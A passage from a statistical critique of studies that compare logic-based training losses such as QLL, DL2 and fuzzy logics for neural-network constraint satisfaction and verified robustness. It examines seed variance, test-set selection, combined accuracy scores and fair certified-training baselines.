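At p = 1 this is exactly cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for classifiers, so training with it on attacked images is a form of standard adversarial training. Flinkow and colleagues used p = 5 for this property on MNIST, which multiplies all the scores by 5 before computing the cross-entropy and divides the result by 5. Training without any logic might therefore achieve much of QLL's 46.0%, compared with the baseline's 0.0%. The clothing/footwear property is a better test of what a logic adds, because it allows mistakes within a group, which ordinary cross-entropy penalizes.

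The control could also score low because its networks are hard to verify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained large networks on attacked MNIST images at ε = 0.1. Attacks failed on 98.97% of the test images, but the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten. Ten images is a small sample. Even if the verifier could prove robustness for 26% of all test images, it would prove none in a random sample of ten about one time in twenty. The networks in the 2026 study are also far smaller, so the control might do much better.

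This problem affects comparisons between logics less, because all the logics get the same search budget. But the searches aren't equally effective, because each logic uses its own loss to search, and searching with the DL2 loss misses many violations that searching with the QLL loss finds. Training with the DL2 loss on violations found with the QLL loss would show whether DL2's weakness lies in the search or in the penalty.

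A logic can also have no effect. For the rule that a network must not predict two opposite faces of a die, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks have the same accuracy as the baseline (83.8%) and the same proved shares at both values of ε (40.9% and 12.4%), with identical standard deviations. These two losses probably had zero slope throughout training, which would make the networks copies of the baseline. If so, the result doesn't show that a fuzzy loss fails to help when it does give a training signal.

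### Choosing which result to report

In the 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data). For their training tables, they chose the point in the last 10% of training with the highest product of prediction accuracy and constraint security on the test set. If they scored the network once per epoch, they reported the best of five results. When a score varies independently between epochs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five is on average about 3.5 points above the mean. This rule raises the reported results more for a logic with less stable training. They describe the rule for the training tables, but not for the networks they verified.

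Choosing a network by its test results also favors networks that happen to suit those particular images. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this effect on ordinary accuracy. In each run they trained 30 versions of a network with different settings, then picked one by its accuracy on separate validation images and one by its accuracy on the test images. On CIFAR-10, picking by test accuracy added 0.08 to 0.18 points, less than the standard deviation between runs, and the ranking of eight architectures stayed the same. On small language datasets, the effect was larger relative to the noise.

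This makes the 2024 rule fairly harmless for ranking the logics, since every network went through the same selection. But Fregonara and colleagues also found that a method tuned on test data gains an advantage over one that is not. A method with more settings to choose from can gain a similar advantage.

In the 2026 study, QLL has the parameter p and STL has a similar parameter, ν. DL2 has no such setting. Flinkow and colleagues tried four values of each parameter on two properties. These are the proved shares at the full training ε, in percent:

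| p or ν | Clothing/footwear: QLL | Clothing/footwear: STL | Opposite faces: QLL | Opposite faces: STL |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 97.4 | 28.4 | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| 2 | 90.4 | 27.2 | 82.9 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 87.2 | 25.8 | 69.7 | 73.5 |
| 10 | 88.0 | 26.6 | 72.1 | 71.5 |

The headline result for clothing/footwear is 97.4%, the best of QLL's four settings, while the main table gives 87.2% for p = 5. Using the best setting instead of p = 5 raises QLL's lead over DL2 from 56.2 to 66.4 points. It doesn't affect the ranking, because even QLL's worst setting is far ahead of DL2's 31.0%. The headline also uses STL's best value, so the comparison between QLL and STL is fair.

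The choice matters much more for the opposite-faces rule. STL leads at settings of 1 and 5, and QLL at 2 and 10. QLL's best setting beats STL's best by 0.5 points, and their averages over the four settings are 75.7% and 75.3%. The two are effectively tied on this rule, although Flinkow and colleagues write that QLL consistently does better than every other logic.

Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing p in advance or by choosing it on images not used for the final result. Choosing among four values of p with the verifier would take up to 17 hours, assuming five runs per value and 100 images per run at 30 seconds each. Using a strong attack instead would be faster.

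Within each experiment in the 2026 study, all networks have the same learning rate, attack settings and number of epochs, and the logic's gradient is always scaled to half the size of the ordinary loss's gradient. Flinkow and colleagues ran five random seeds and did not tune settings for individual logics. This lack of tuning fits the advice in *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) to give all methods identical budgets for choosing their settings. The shared values could still suit one logic better than another.

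### Accuracy and proofs in one score

Both comparisons of logics pick the best result by multiplying accuracy by a second measure, which is constraint security in the 2024 comparison and proved share in the 2026 one. Under the 2026 measure, a network with 95% accuracy and a proved share of 60% gets the same score (57.0%) as one with 60% accuracy and a proved share of 95%, though few users would consider them equally good.

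The product of accuracy and the share of cases proved responds to relative changes, so when few cases are proved, a small rise in that share can offset a large drop in accuracy. Going from 90% accuracy and 2% proved to 46% accuracy and 4% proved raises the score from 1.80% to 1.84%, although the network now gets more than half of its answers wrong.

The 2024 results for standard robustness on Fashion-MNIST contain a substantial trade:

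| Network | Accuracy (%) | Constraint security (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 89.79 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| DL2 | 79.22 | 58.14 | 46.1 |
| Fuzzy logic | 75.23 | 86.89 | 65.4 |

Fuzzy logic does clearly better on the product, but its accuracy is 14.6 points below the baseline. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application, so readers need both figures, which the 2024 comparison reports. The accuracy loss is much smaller in the 2026 results. At p = 1 on clothing/footwear, QLL's accuracy is 2.5 points lower than DL2's, with 66.4 more points proved.

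Small changes in the formula can also change which logic ranks first. For the similar-classes rules on CIFAR-10, Flinkow and colleagues mark Goguen logic, a fuzzy logic, as the best. Its accuracy of 52.50% and constraint security of 79.65% give a product of 41.8%. Gödel logic has a product of 50.7%, so it should rank first under the stated rule. Goguen logic ranks first only if constraint accuracy on random points is a third factor, which may be how they chose it.

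For classification robustness, the product counts accuracy twice, because the proved share already excludes misclassified images (apart from ties).

### One good run out of five

The 2026 study reports each result as the mean ± standard deviation of five training runs. Each run uses a different random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights. For classification robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.2, DL2's proved share is 10.4 ± 21.6%. A standard deviation twice the mean suggests that the results differed greatly between runs, and these two numbers are enough to reconstruct most of the individual results.

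The five proved shares must add up to 5 · 10.4 = 52. The standard deviation of 21.6 must be the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four. Dividing by five would give at most 20.8, even with one run at 52% and four at 0%. If each run's result is a whole percentage, one run must have proved 49% and the other four 3% between them. A best run of 48% would give a standard deviation of at most 21.1, and a best run of 50% would give at least 22.1.

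The typical DL2 run therefore proved 0% or 1%, and no run was close to the average of 10.4%. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, DL2's 6.2 ± 13.3% likewise comes from one run at 30%, one at 1% and three at 0%. Researchers who trained only once would probably have concluded that DL2 does not help with this property, but one time in five they would have reported a large success.

QLL's result on MNIST, 46.0 ± 23.2%, also varies a lot. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for its long-run average is about 17% to 75%. The same formula gives −16% to 37% for DL2, which includes impossible negative values, so the formula doesn't suit such lopsided results.

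A better summary here is the probability that a run of one method scores higher than a run of the other, a measure Fregonara and colleagues take from earlier work on variance in benchmarks. With a standard deviation of 23.2, none of the five QLL runs can be below 4%, so all of them score higher than DL2's four weak runs. At least one QLL run must be above DL2's fifth run, at 49%, and at least one must be below it. QLL therefore scores higher in 21 to 24 of the 25 pairings (84% to 96%). This is good evidence for QLL, but a single QLL run could still score lower than an unusually good DL2 run.

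The verification table in the 2024 comparison gives no spread between runs. At ε = 0.4, the proved share is 14.6% for DL2 and 5.4% for fuzzy logic, a difference of 9.2 points. In the 2026 study, DL2's standard deviation for the same kind of property was 10.3 points. If both logics varied that much, a single run of each would typically differ by more than 9.2 points even if the logics were equally good.

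### Different runs and different images

The ± in the 2026 tables covers variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same fixed subset. The averages over five runs move in steps of 0.2 percentage points, so this subset almost certainly had 100 images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (50 could not produce an average of 97.4%). A few entries for fuzzy logics don't fit five runs. One is an unknown share of 0.5 ± 0.6%, which four runs with 0, 0, 1 and 1 unknown images would give, so one run may be missing.

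The baseline's 19.0 ± 0.0% on clothing/footwear probably consists entirely of trousers and bags. These two classes make up 20% of the full test set, so the sampling error is one point even though the spread between runs is zero.

For QLL's 46.0%, the choice of 100 images gives a standard error of up to 5.0 points, and the choice of five seeds gives one of 23.2/√5 = 10.4 points. The combined standard error is about 11.5 points. Verifying 1,000 images instead of 100 would reduce it only to 10.5, while training 20 networks instead of five would reduce it to 7.2. Training more networks would also need fewer queries (2,000 instead of 5,000), but four times as much training.

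Comparing networks on the same images removes part of the sampling error, because some images are hard for every network. For each of 10,000 MNIST images, Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified-training networks the verifier could prove robust at ε = 0.3. The verifier failed for all six on 452 images. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be 0.

Suppose that, on the same 100 images, the verifier proves 46 for network A and 36 for network B. If these are treated as separate samples, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 6.9 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose 35 images are proved for both networks, 53 for neither, 11 only for A and 1 only for B. A paired test uses only the 12 images on which the results differ. If each of those were equally likely to favour A or B, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur only 0.6%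 of the time. If 26 images were proved only for A and 16 only for B, the totals would be the same, but the evidence would be much weaker.

The totals in the 2024 comparison are enough for such a test, even without the result for each image. At ε = 0.4, the network trained with DL2 has 73 proofs and the one trained with fuzzy logic has 27. Assuming that both were tested on the same 500 images, the least favourable case for DL2 is that no image was proved for both networks. That gives a split of 73 to 27, which chance would almost never produce. So the choice of images doesn't explain DL2's lead in proofs within 30 seconds, but the choice of seed might.

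To compare training methods, researchers can pair runs by seed instead. The 2026 study seems to allow this, because its dice networks include some that match the baseline, which suggests that each seed gave every logic the same starting weights. However, five pairs are very few. Even if one logic won all five, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold. Six wins out of six would give 3.1%. Fregonara and colleagues used 30 paired runs for each architecture.

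### What happened when certified training got fair baselines

Researchers in certified training have already had to correct for weak baselines. New papers often copied results for older methods from earlier publications, although the training schedules, verifiers and time limits differed. Mao and colleagues reimplemented six methods in one library, tuned each one, and used the same architecture and verifier for all of them.

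The oldest of these methods, interval bound propagation (IBP), trains on bounds from interval arithmetic. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published proved shares were 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best newer methods, so IBP's failure rate was 8.15% higher in relative terms. With equal treatment, the shares were 93.80% and 93.95%, and IBP's failure rate was 2.48% higher.

Most of IBP's improvement seems to come from tuning. The corrected code gave 93.18% with the old settings, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues warn that the effects of tuning and of the code correction can't be fully separated, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not.

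Random seeds account for much of the gap left after tuning. Over three seeds, IBP averaged 93.82 ± 0.10% and TAPS, the best newer method, 93.90 ± 0.11%. MTL-IBP, which had shared the published record of 93.62%, averaged the same as IBP. The earlier papers had reported the best of three seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points, picking the best of three would alone add roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points, as much as the remaining gap.

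MTL-IBP kept most of its published lead over IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The lead was 10.4 points as published and 8.7 points over three seeds, far more than the variation between runs. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SABR had a published lead of 2.5 points over CROWN-IBP, but CROWN-IBP was ahead by an average of 0.6 points over three seeds.

*CTBENCH* also involves some selection, because Mao and colleagues certified on the same images they used to guide the tuning. They did this for every method, and Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings hardly change when all methods are treated the same way.

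These methods would also make a strong baseline for logic losses. IBP reached 93.8% on classification robustness at ε = 0.3, while on the same property at ε = 0.2, QLL reached 46.0% and the baseline 0.0%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the *CTBENCH* networks have over 10 million weights and the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. Training the small networks from the 2026 study with IBP, and verifying them on the same images within 30 seconds, would give a fair comparison.
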